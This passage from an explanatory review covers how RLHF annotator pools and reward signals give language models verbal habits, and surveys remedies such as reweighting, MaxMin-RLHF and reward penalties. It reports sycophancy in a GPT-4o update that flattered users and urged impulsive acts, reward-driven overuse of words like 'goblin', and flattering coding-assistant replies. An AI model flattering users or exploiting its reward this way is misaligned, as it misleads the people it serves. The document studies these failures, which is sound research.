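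Chooi proposes a good follow-up comparing Kenya, which the shutdown affected, with the Philippines, which it did not. Both countries have corpora of the same type as the Nigerian one. If annotators influenced the models' English, Llama 3.1 should have moved away from Kenyan English but stayed as close to Philippine English as before. If it moved away from both by the same amount, Meta's training recipe would be the better explanation.

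### Goblins in ChatGPT

When ChatGPT began using the word "goblin" unusually often, OpenAI could study the habit knowing how the model had been trained. The company noticed it in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times asked colleagues to include it in a check of verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model mostly used the creatures in metaphors. The increase caused little alarm until GPT-5.4, when usage jumped again.

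The first clue was that the goblins appeared mostly in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. It came with instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions alone could have explained some of this, so OpenAI also looked at the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure is a share of datasets, not of answer pairs, and it counts a slight lean the same as a large one, so it can't be converted into a reward gap.

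So a reward designed for playfulness also favored one particular way of being playful, and tuning produced more and more of it. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. The problem was repetition across answers, so this looks like overshoot.

#### How the habit spread

During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy personality instructions, although the reward applied only to answers given with them.

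The same network produces all the answers, so training it on one kind of prompt also affects its answers to others. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't predict this. Under that formula, a reward given only with Nerdy instructions would not change answers given without them.

OpenAI describes a second route, in which developers reuse a model's own answers as examples for later fine-tuning. If some highly rewarded answers mention goblins, fine-tuning on them teaches the model to mention goblins more often, and the next set of examples then contains even more of them. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

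It is unclear how much each route contributed. OpenAI reports no experiment in which it removed only the reused answers, and GPT-5.5 began training before the company had found the faulty reward. But if reuse matters, a company could replace all its annotators and still pass on the old pool's favourite words by training new models on answers that earlier models wrote. Something like this might explain why Llama 3.1 kept using "delve", though there is no direct evidence for it.

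#### The fixes

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the data.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, where employees had noticed the habit immediately. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless doing so is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The instruction hides the habit but doesn't remove it from the model. OpenAI also published a command for users who want the goblin references back.

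The case is the best public evidence that a reward can create a verbal habit in a leading model, but we can't learn anything about annotators from it, because OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from human votes, another model's judgments or written criteria. If people did vote, we don't know who they were or whether other people would have liked the mentions of goblins less.

### Thumbs-up data and the flattering GPT-4o

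In the second case that OpenAI explained, part of the reward did come from people. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

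OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and has not published the effect of each change.

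In an invented example of how an added signal can do this, the main reward subtracts 0.2 for a flattering answer and the thumbs data add 0.5. If the thumbs data have a tenth of the weight in the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.13. If they have three tenths, flattery raises it by 0.01. Once their weight passes two sevenths, harder tuning produces more flattery.

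#### Who clicks?

ChatGPT's own users rated these answers, so in one respect the raters represented the target population better than any group of contractors could. But clicking is voluntary, which suggests that the people who click differ from those who don't, though OpenAI doesn't report this. If 20% of users enjoyed flattery and clicked five times as often as everyone else, they would supply 56% of the clicks.

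OpenAI blames the timing of the feedback more than the people who gave it. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it says that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A user may enjoy being told that a business plan is brilliant and regret it a month later. If so, immediate feedback would have had the same fault even if every user had given it.

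The tests before launch fit this diagnosis better than the idea that the users who click are unrepresentative. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some of the evidence was thumbs data, which was unlikely to reveal a problem with thumbs data. But OpenAI also looks at usage patterns in such tests, which include users who never click a thumb. To find out whether the users who click are unusual, OpenAI could ask a random sample of users to rate answers that others had rated by clicking, and compare the results.

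Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the company's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since added tests for sycophancy and said that it would block a launch over personality problems even when the metrics look good.

OpenAI also concedes that with 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, "a single default can't capture every preference". That would be true even if the votes were perfectly representative. But sycophancy is a more general failing than the overuse of a regional word, and unusual annotators aren't needed to explain it, since people like being agreed with.

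### Habits that change with each release

Newer models have new habits, which several people have started to count. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, compared recent models with human writers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the em dash 88% less than people did before ChatGPT, and it used well-known signs of AI writing 29% less overall than human writers. But its statements about what something is not were 12 times as frequent as in human writing. Claude made comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" 82 times as often as people did, and Gemini used intensifiers 13 times as often.

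Developers seem to be suppressing the habits that people complain about while other habits grow unnoticed. Jadhav (2026) describes the same cycle in *Claudialect*, a blog post about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In July 2025, Claude Code asked a user for permission to delete some code. The user typed "Yes please", and it replied "You're absolutely right!" A bug report made the phrase famous. By Jadhav's account, people file bug reports about such phrases, track them on websites and print them on mugs, and the phrases then disappear with the next model.

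The set of overused words began to change early. When Juzek and Ward repeated their test with GPT-4o-mini, "delves" had fallen from 183 uses per million words to 23, while "underscore" had risen from 18 to 1,365. They warn that differences in method may account for some of this, and say that OpenAI may also have intervened deliberately or annotators may have reacted to overuse.

Where annotators grew up does not easily explain this turnover on its own. Dialects change slowly, so annotators whose English favoured "delve" in 2022 should have kept favouring it. Annotators' awareness of AI clichés, however, can change in months, and so can a company's instructions or its choice of reward signals. A company can also switch to annotators in another country, as the Remotasks shutdown shows, so a dialect effect remains possible if the pool of annotators keeps changing.

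Some of the habits go beyond single words. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compared frontier models' writing with paraphrases of it and found that the models overused rare word combinations, verbs made from nouns and sentences with inanimate subjects, all of which take more effort to read. Voters who wanted easier reading would presumably vote against these features, so if votes did encourage them, the voters must have mistaken difficulty for quality or liked something else that came with it.

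In *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, Dolan (2026) reports on a study of sentences such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Early results suggest that models overuse this construction in some genres and underuse it in others. A reward that favoured the construction everywhere would make it more common in every genre where the base model already used it. A mixed pattern could mean that the reward depends on the type of text, or that the model learned the construction from one type and carries it into others. Counting the construction at each stage of training, as Parikh did for "serendipity", would at least show when the pattern appeared.

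## Remedies: changing who is asked and how answers are combined

When the choice of annotators skews a reward, a developer can recruit different people or count the existing votes differently. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests recruiting a more varied workforce of annotators or adjusting the dataset after collection.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes diverse annotator pools, which contain a wide range of people, from representative ones, whose makeup roughly tracks the population's. A pool with one annotator from each of 40 countries would be diverse but not representative, because Iceland would have as many votes as India.

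Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest selecting annotators the way organisers select members of citizens' assemblies, or using stratified sampling, which fixes each group's share in advance. In the two-group "delve" example, random recruitment has a one-in-ten chance of giving the word a positive reward. A quota of four group A members in a pool of 40 would remove that risk.

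### Reweighting the votes

A developer who already has a lopsided dataset can reweight it. Each vote from group $g$ gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{\text{group } g\text{'s share of the target population}}{\text{group } g\text{'s share of the pool}},$$

and training multiplies the loss on each comparison by the weight of the person who made it. Here is the calculation for 1,000 comparisons from the "delve" pool, in which group A supplies 80% of the votes but makes up 10% of the target population.

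| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Votes for the word | 480 | 96 | 576 |
| Weight of each vote | 0.125 | 4.5 | |
| Weighted comparisons | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Weighted votes for the word | 60 | 432 | 492 |

The word's share falls from 57.6% to 49.2%, which is the target population's figure, so its reward changes from positive to slightly negative.

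The cost is precision, because 200 comparisons now carry 90% of the weight. The standard formula for the effective sample size gives

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.125^2 + 200 \times 4.5^2} \approx 246.$$

The standard error doubles, from 1.6 percentage points to 3.2. Because 49.2% is close to an even split, the word would still earn a positive reward by chance about 40% of the time. Distinguishing 49.2% from 50% by two standard errors would take about 63,500 comparisons from this pool, compared with 15,600 from a representative one.

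Even so, reweighting is worth it here because it removes an error of 8.4 points. But with 1,000 comparisons from this pool, it reduces the typical error only if the two groups' rates differ by more than about 4 points. With 100,000 comparisons, the threshold is 0.4 points.

The number of people matters as well as the number of votes. If the pool has 40 annotators, the eight from group B each account for more than a tenth of the result, and one person with an unusually strong dislike of "delve" could change its sign.

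To calculate the weights, the developer has to choose a target population and know which group each annotator belongs to. The groups also have to reflect whatever causes the preference. If a liking for "delve" comes from schooling, weights based on age won't correct it. Dividing annotators by country, age and schooling at once would cover more possible causes, but some combinations would then contain only one or two people, with very large weights. Weighting also can't make up for a combination with nobody in it.

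Reweighting also assumes that the group B members in the pool vote like those outside it. People who take annotation work may be younger or more hurried than the rest of their group. If group B's annotators chose the word 52% of the time while group B at large chose it 48%, the weighted share would be 52.8%, and the word would earn a positive reward again.

### One reward per group

Even with perfect weights, a single reward can serve a minority badly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower limit on how far the pooled reward must be from group $u$'s own:

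$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

The left side is the distance between the parameters of the two reward models. On the right, $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback, $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ bounds the size of the reward model's features. With two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the difference between their preferences. For group B in the "delve" pool, $\varepsilon(1-\eta_u)$ is 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096, which equals the gap between the pool's 57.6% and group B's 48%.

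From this they derive what they call an impossibility result. A policy tuned on the pooled reward must score lower on a group's own reward than a policy tuned for that group alone. The guaranteed shortfall is larger for small or distinctive groups and grows with optimisation pressure. But no single policy can be ideal for two groups that want different things, so the same objection applies to the policy they propose instead.

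Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts annotators into a fixed number of groups. It starts with one reward model per group, assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their votes, retrains each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats until the groups settle. This takes a record of which votes came from the same person, but no demographic information. The policy then maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off:

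$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Each tuning step finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward, regardless of group size.

Comparing groups in this way is difficult because votes determine only the differences in reward between answers. Adding 5 to all of group B's scores changes no prediction about its votes, but it could make group A the worst-off group. The votes therefore can't determine where to set each group's zero, and that choice can change the result of MaxMin-RLHF. For example, "delve" might start in 1% of answers, with β = 10. If an answer without the word counts as zero for both groups, using the word makes group B worst off, and MaxMin-RLHF cuts the word to 0.45% of answers. If an answer with the word counts as zero, group A is worst off whenever the word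 is missing, and the word rises to 37%. If each group's average reward under the base policy counts as zero, any change hurts one group, and the word stays at 1%.

#### Results for MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews written by GPT-2. In the simulated preference data, 80% of annotators wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short.

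A larger test used the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2, with GPT-4 playing annotators with two opposing sets of preferences. The sorting procedure put every annotator in the right group by the fourth round. A single reward model predicted the second group's votes with 70.4% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% when the first group was ten times larger. GPT-4 then compared the tuned models' answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. Each cell below gives the win rate by the first group's standard, then by the second's.

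| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF appears to have been trained on groups of equal size, so the fair comparison is with the middle column. The second group's win rate was 2 to 8 points higher than in that column, but with 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the max-min rule helps, though it does show that a single reward serves a small group poorly.

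#### When the group is small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share of the data fell, and the two groups came near parity only when that share reached about 20%. The cause is a lack of data from the minority. The error in a group's reward shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, so a group that supplies 1% of the data has ten times the error it would have if it supplied all of it.

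SharedRep-RLHF instead has the groups share most of the reward model. A frozen language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, a layer trained on everyone's votes condenses these into a few shared features, and each group has its own weights on those features. Policy training still favours the worst-off group. If both groups value clarity, the model can learn what clarity looks like from the majority's votes and needs the minority's votes only to learn how much the minority values it.

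They compared the methods on film reviews and school maths problems, using scoring programs instead of annotators. For reviews, the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted a mixture of brevity and positive sentiment. For maths, the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted answers that teach by asking questions. The table gives the minority's average score. A policy tuned on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths.

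| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was tiny. On the maths task, MaxMin-RLHF overtook it when the minority share reached 15%, perhaps because a group with enough data of its own does better without features learned mostly from other people. MaxMin-RLHF's maths scores were erratic, falling from 0.24 at 1% to 0.14 at 5%, so retraining might change some of these results.

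In both tasks, the groups shared something by design. But a dislike of one word may be specific to one group, in which case the shared features might not represent it at all. In the "delve" pool, group B casts only a fifth of the votes, although it makes up nine tenths of the target population.

These methods also take a lot of compute. *MPO* (2025) notes that MaxMin-RLHF has to train several reward models and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and it proposes a way to combine policies that takes less compute.

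### Working without group labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning for data with hidden context, where nobody recorded who voted or by what criterion. Instead of a single score, the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is

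$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose an answer usually beats good answers but sometimes loses to terrible ones. One score can't explain both results, but a wide range can, because some people may love the answer while others hate it.

The statistic $r^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves, and hidden context accounts for the rest. On Anthropic's public preference data, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness votes, 0.77 for the harmlessness votes and 0.53 for the two combined. A developer could have seen from this drop that the combined data contained two different standards.

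To be more cautious, the developer can also score each answer near the bottom of its range instead of at the mean. In a version of the model that predicts a histogram instead of a bell curve, this cut the share of trick prompts on which the harmful answer scored higher from 32% to 13%, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Cautious scoring was 66% accurate on helpfulness, two percentage points lower than the ordinary model.

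If one group loved "delve" and another hated it, answers containing the word would get a wide range of scores, and cautious scoring would make the word rarer. But the disagreement in the two-group example adds only about 1% to the variance that ordinary inconsistency in people's votes already produces, so the model would probably miss it. And if everyone in the pool likes the word, there is no disagreement to detect, however much the public dislikes it.

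Asking each annotator more than once would help show how their preferences differ. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one, but two per person can reveal the mix of preferences under fairly mild conditions. For example, if every annotator chooses "delve" 57.6% of the time, 33% of them will choose it twice in a row, but if 57.6% of annotators always choose it and the rest never do, 57.6% will choose it twice. For the mild split between groups A and B, however, a developer would need about 45,000 people voting twice to detect any difference between annotators.

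*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* estimates the size of each group from anonymous comparisons. People whose favourite opening is "delve into" vote for it against every alternative, so their share can't exceed its lowest win rate. If "delve into" gets 49% of the votes against "explore", at most 49% of people can favour it most. The method then tries to give each answer roughly in proportion to its share of supporters. But these are shares of the annotators, so a pool that is 80% group A still produces a policy that mostly follows group A.

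### Personalised rewards

A personalised reward model scores an answer based on the user as well as the prompt. Few people cast enough votes to train a model of their own. According to Halpern and colleagues, these methods therefore learn a small set of shared components from everyone and estimate each user's mix of them from a handful of votes. If one component were a liking for formal vocabulary, for example, the chatbot could use "delve" only with people who like it.

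*PEBS* (2026) handles the small number of votes per person with partial pooling, a standard statistical method that moves each person's estimate towards the group's average, and moves it further the fewer votes that person has cast. Suppose individual rates of choosing "delve" vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points. After ten comparisons, the person's own votes and the group's average should get about equal weight, so someone who rejected the word nine times out of ten gets an estimated rate of 30%. But if 1% of answers contain the word, a user would have to judge about 500 ordinary pairs to see ten in which only one answer contained it.

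New users get the average, which includes the old annotator pool's preference for "delve" if it comes from that pool. The available reward models are also imperfect at predicting individuals' preferences. *PEBS* cites a benchmark of personal preferences on which the best model reached 75.9% accuracy, and another test in which a reward model's accuracy was only weakly related to the quality of the policy tuned with it.

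A more serious worry is that a personalised reward model learns to reward whatever its user likes, including agreement. Users' thumbs-up ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery even though OpenAI pooled them across users. With personalised reward models, the users who most enjoy flattery would get the most of it. Halpern and colleagues mention the risk of reinforcing people's existing views and calls to limit personalisation. A developer could personalise vocabulary, spelling and length while keeping the same standard for everyone on factual accuracy and on telling users they are wrong.

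Conitzer and colleagues consider the coarser option of giving each country or like-minded group its own AI system. They warn that this could divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that systems with different goals might come into conflict. These problems seem unlikely if the systems differ only in word choice.

### Choosing a voting rule

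Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Standard RLHF already combines preferences, roughly by Borda count, but developers rarely discuss it as a voting rule. The researchers expect that choosing the rule deliberately would make AI systems fairer and more widely accepted, and that asking a broader range of people would also make the systems more accurate on questions of fact.

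The rule used to combine rankings can change which answer wins. In one example, 23 voters rank three answers. Four voters rank them A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. C wins under the Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the answer with the fewest first places and transfers its votes. B wins under ranked pairs, which here discards the narrowest of three conflicting majorities.

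One of their proposals is to have a jury rank each set of answers and to train the reward model on the jury's collective ranking. If the pool is skewed, this could amplify its bias. Suppose juries of five from the "delve" pool compare answers that differ only in that word, and the developer keeps only the majority verdict. The answer with "delve" wins 57.6% of individual votes but 64% of verdicts, which nearly doubles the word's reward gap, from 0.306 to 0.577. At β = 10, the tuned model would use the word in 76% of its answers, compared with 18% if the reward model were trained on individual votes. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects already reduce disagreement to a majority verdict before training.

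Another proposal is to train a model to predict any person's rating from characteristics such as age or country, then use it to simulate the votes of a representative sample. However, Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details barely help predict new people's ratings. This is a serious objection, especially since they used the same kind of architecture as a reward model. Simulated voters might differ from one another far less than real ones do.

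This objection applies less to reweighting, because a group difference that barely helps predict individual choices can still affect the reward. In the "delve" pool, always guessing that the annotator will choose the word is right 57.6% of the time. Knowing each annotator's group raises that to only 58.4%, yet reweighting by group reverses the sign of the reward.

The rule for combining ratings also affects how much annotators gain by exaggerating. Suppose two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. The average is 5, and the third person can pull it down to 4 by giving a 0. The median is 6 in both cases, so exaggerating gains them nothing. But the median also ignores how strongly people feel. In the college-admissions example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the median rating would follow the well-off majority and leave out Pell Grants, while average ratings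 would favour including them. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that averages can also give great influence to a few people with extreme preferences.

So a perfectly representative majority can still choose badly, and overshoot can still make a model overuse a word that the majority only slightly prefers. The Borda count's tendency to favour broadly acceptable answers also has a drawback for style. Halpern and colleagues cite the classic criticism that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

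Even a well-chosen rule for combining annotators' preferences may fail when the reward model is trained. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with limited flexibility can give the lower score to whichever of two answers every annotator prefers, because the same parameters must also fit all the other comparisons.

### Whose English should be the norm?

All these remedies make sense only if the annotators' taste needs correcting. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* leaves open whether it does. It points out that workers in the Global South are now influencing language technology used around the world, whereas linguistic influence has mostly flowed the other way. If companies discard these workers' preferences because readers in London or San Francisco complain, they restore the old direction of influence and override people who are economically insecure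 and already have little power over the product.

The case for correction is that the annotators were supposed to stand in for users, and nobody agreed to let them set a standard for written English. A company that serves people everywhere has no more reason to spread one group's formal style than Silicon Valley's.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* helps explain why people disagree about whether designers should overrule annotators. If annotators are there to extend the designers' own judgment, designers who dislike "delve" can overrule annotators who like it. If the votes are evidence, for instance about what users want, they count only as far as they predict users' choices. If annotators have authority as members of the public, overruling them is much harder to justify, but that authority depends on the pool being randomly chosen and representative, which commercial pools are not.

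Choosing a target population doesn't avoid the question either. The sign of the word's reward depends on group A's share of that population, so a developer who counts only paying subscribers and one who counts everyone who reads English could draw opposite conclusions from the same votes.

Developers could address much of the complaint about "delve" by reducing the model's use of the word to a rate found in some human community. ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" in scientific abstracts far more often than "delve" appears in the written Nigerian English that Chooi examined. The genres differ, but nothing suggests that Nigerians write the way ChatGPT did. Banning the word, or training the model to treat it as a mistake, would mean deciding that formal Nigerian usage is wrong.

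## Remedies: correcting the reward and restraining optimisation

A developer who knows that the annotators overrate a word can keep their votes and deduct from the reward of every answer that contains the word. The right deduction is hard to choose, because the policy will still overuse the word if the deduction is too small, and will learn to avoid it even where it is the right word if the deduction is too large.

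### The smallest sufficient penalty

Shapira and colleagues worked out the amount for a developer who wants to make sure that tuning does not make a feature more common. Many policies meet that condition, including the base policy itself, so they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary tuning would produce. They prove that there is exactly one, and that a developer gets it by running ordinary RLHF after subtracting

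$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

from the reward of every answer with the feature. As before, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among the base policy's answers with and without it.

In the two-group example, "delve" adds 0.306 to the reward of any answer, so $m_1 = e^{0.306\beta}\,m_0$. The logarithm of the ratio $m_1/m_0$ is 0.306β, and dividing it by β gives a penalty of 0.306, whatever the tuning strength β. With this penalty, at β = 10, the word stays in 1% of answers instead of rising to 18%.

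When the gap varies between answers, the penalty depends on β, and the average gap can be a poor estimate of it. In the earlier example, where "delve" suits 90% of the answers that use it and is ridiculous in the rest, the average gap was −0.13. A developer who cancelled the average would add 0.13 to the word's reward and make the word spread faster. The formula instead gives a penalty of 0.51 at β = 1 and 0.61 at β = 10.

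Shapira and colleagues proved this result but did not test the correction in training. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N output less sycophantic. Nobody has shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of tuning than a cruder one.

The penalty also needs a reliable detector. A text search finds every use of a single word such as "delve", but agreement can be implicit, and a policy tuned against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

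### Counterexamples in the training data

Developers can also correct the preference data so that the reward model learns the right score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tried this on the five features it had audited. The researchers took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and added the altered pairs to the training data with the same winners. After retraining, the reward models went against the human majority in 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. Their scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

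| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |

The method made the models worse on lists and flattery because they had not been overrating either. They had favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often. But in every added pair the answer with the feature loses, whatever people think of that feature, so the pairs don't show where the correction should stop. Similarly, the unanimous pairs of Zhang, Xiong and colleagues put no limit on how strongly a reward model favours bold text.

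Kumar and colleagues used a more balanced design against the biases for "I am a woman." and similar prefixes. They made three versions of each comparison, attached randomly chosen prefixes to both answers and kept the original label. Each prefix then appears about equally often on preferred and rejected answers, so the loss is lowest when the prefix has no effect on the score. This pushes the reward gap towards zero but not past it. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B came to score the gender prefixes nearly equally and lost almost no accuracy, although it also came to give higher scores to answers with no prefix.

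For "delve", a developer could have a language model insert or remove the word at random in both answers and keep the annotators' labels. That would treat the word as irrelevant to every vote. Kumar and colleagues made the same assumption about their prefixes, where it is easy to accept. But some annotators may have chosen an answer partly because it contained "delve", and whether those votes should count is in dispute.

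### Editing a finished reward model

Retraining is expensive, so Fein and colleagues correct reward models that are already trained. Just before its last layer, a reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers average $h$ over answers with a feature, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and over the same answers without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that stands for the feature. They then remove some or all of that direction from every answer:

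$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

In most reward models the last layer multiplies $h$ by a list of weights $w$, so the edit lowers the reward by $\alpha\,(w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$. This is another penalty, in which $p \cdot h$ detects the feature and $w \cdot p$ is how much the model had been rewarding it.

The edit worked for length, hedging and, in some models, the order of the options. In best-of-64 sampling on school maths problems, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Removing all three directions at once lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3%.

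The right strength for the edit varies between models. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for stated confidence completely ($\alpha = 1$), the correlation between the confidence that the model favoured and its accuracy rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen 8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama 8B. The method failed on sycophancy, because whenever the models agreed less with users who were wrong, they also agreed less with users who were right, or something else got worse.

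*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) fixes certain neurons in a reward model at their median values whenever the model scores an answer. These are neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. The paper tests this on two reward models, GRM and FsfairX, by having each choose the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts.

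| | GRM (2B) | FsfairX (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons fixed | 1.7% | 0.085% |
| Winner is longer than loser | 54.9% → 51.7% | 63.2% → 63.4% |
| Winner has more exclamation marks | 67.6% → 61.9% | 52.0% → 53.0% |
| Winner has more bold text | 65.3% → 65.0% | 67.1% → 68.3% |

The edit reduced some of GRM's biases but had almost no effect on FsfairX, perhaps because the search for the best settings selected so few of FsfairX's neurons. Even with GRM, little of the improvement carried over to the policy. Gemma 2 used 14.8 bold markers per answer before tuning, 21.2 after tuning on the original GRM's choices, and 20.1 after tuning on the edited GRM's choices, so the edit prevented about a sixth of the increase.

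### Separating taste from quality

The methods so far treat the reward model as the thing to repair. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, model the annotators instead. The developer declares a feature, and each annotator $k$ gets a number $\theta_k$ for how much they favour it apart from quality:

$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2) + \theta_k(\delta_1 - \delta_2)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it does not. Training fits the policy, which contains the reward implicitly as in ordinary DPO, and the biases together. When an annotator who likes formatting chooses the formatted answer, the bias explains part of the vote and the policy learns less from it. When the same annotator chooses the plain answer, the policy learns more.

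They also prove that the votes determine how the annotators' biases differ from one another but not their average level, a limit that matters for every remedy in this section. If every bias rises by some amount and the reward for the feature falls by the same amount, the predicted votes stay the same. In the "delve" example, the votes establish that group A's liking for the word exceeds group B's by 0.485. But the same votes fit a reward of 0.306 with an average bias of 0, a reward of 0 with an average bias of 0.306, or a reward of −0.032, the word's value to the target population, with an average bias of 0.338.

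Someone has to decide how much of the annotators' liking for a feature is bias. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature about as common as it was in the base policy, which is also the aim of the minimal penalty. A developer can set a different target rate. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the level from a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased. For "delve", a sample of the target population could provide these judgments. If the developer already knows that the annotator pool's rate is 57.6%, about 140 votes from the sample on pairs that differ only in the word would be enough to distinguish that rate from the target population's 49.2% by two standard errors. Establishing that the population slightly dislikes the word would take about 15,600 votes.

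#### Results for BA-DPO

In a test with simulated annotators, Ferrara and colleagues ended each answer with a signature and built in a preference for names that signalled a particular gender or race. Before tuning, the policies used the favoured names about half the time. Ordinary DPO raised that share to 96–99%, and BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the increase.

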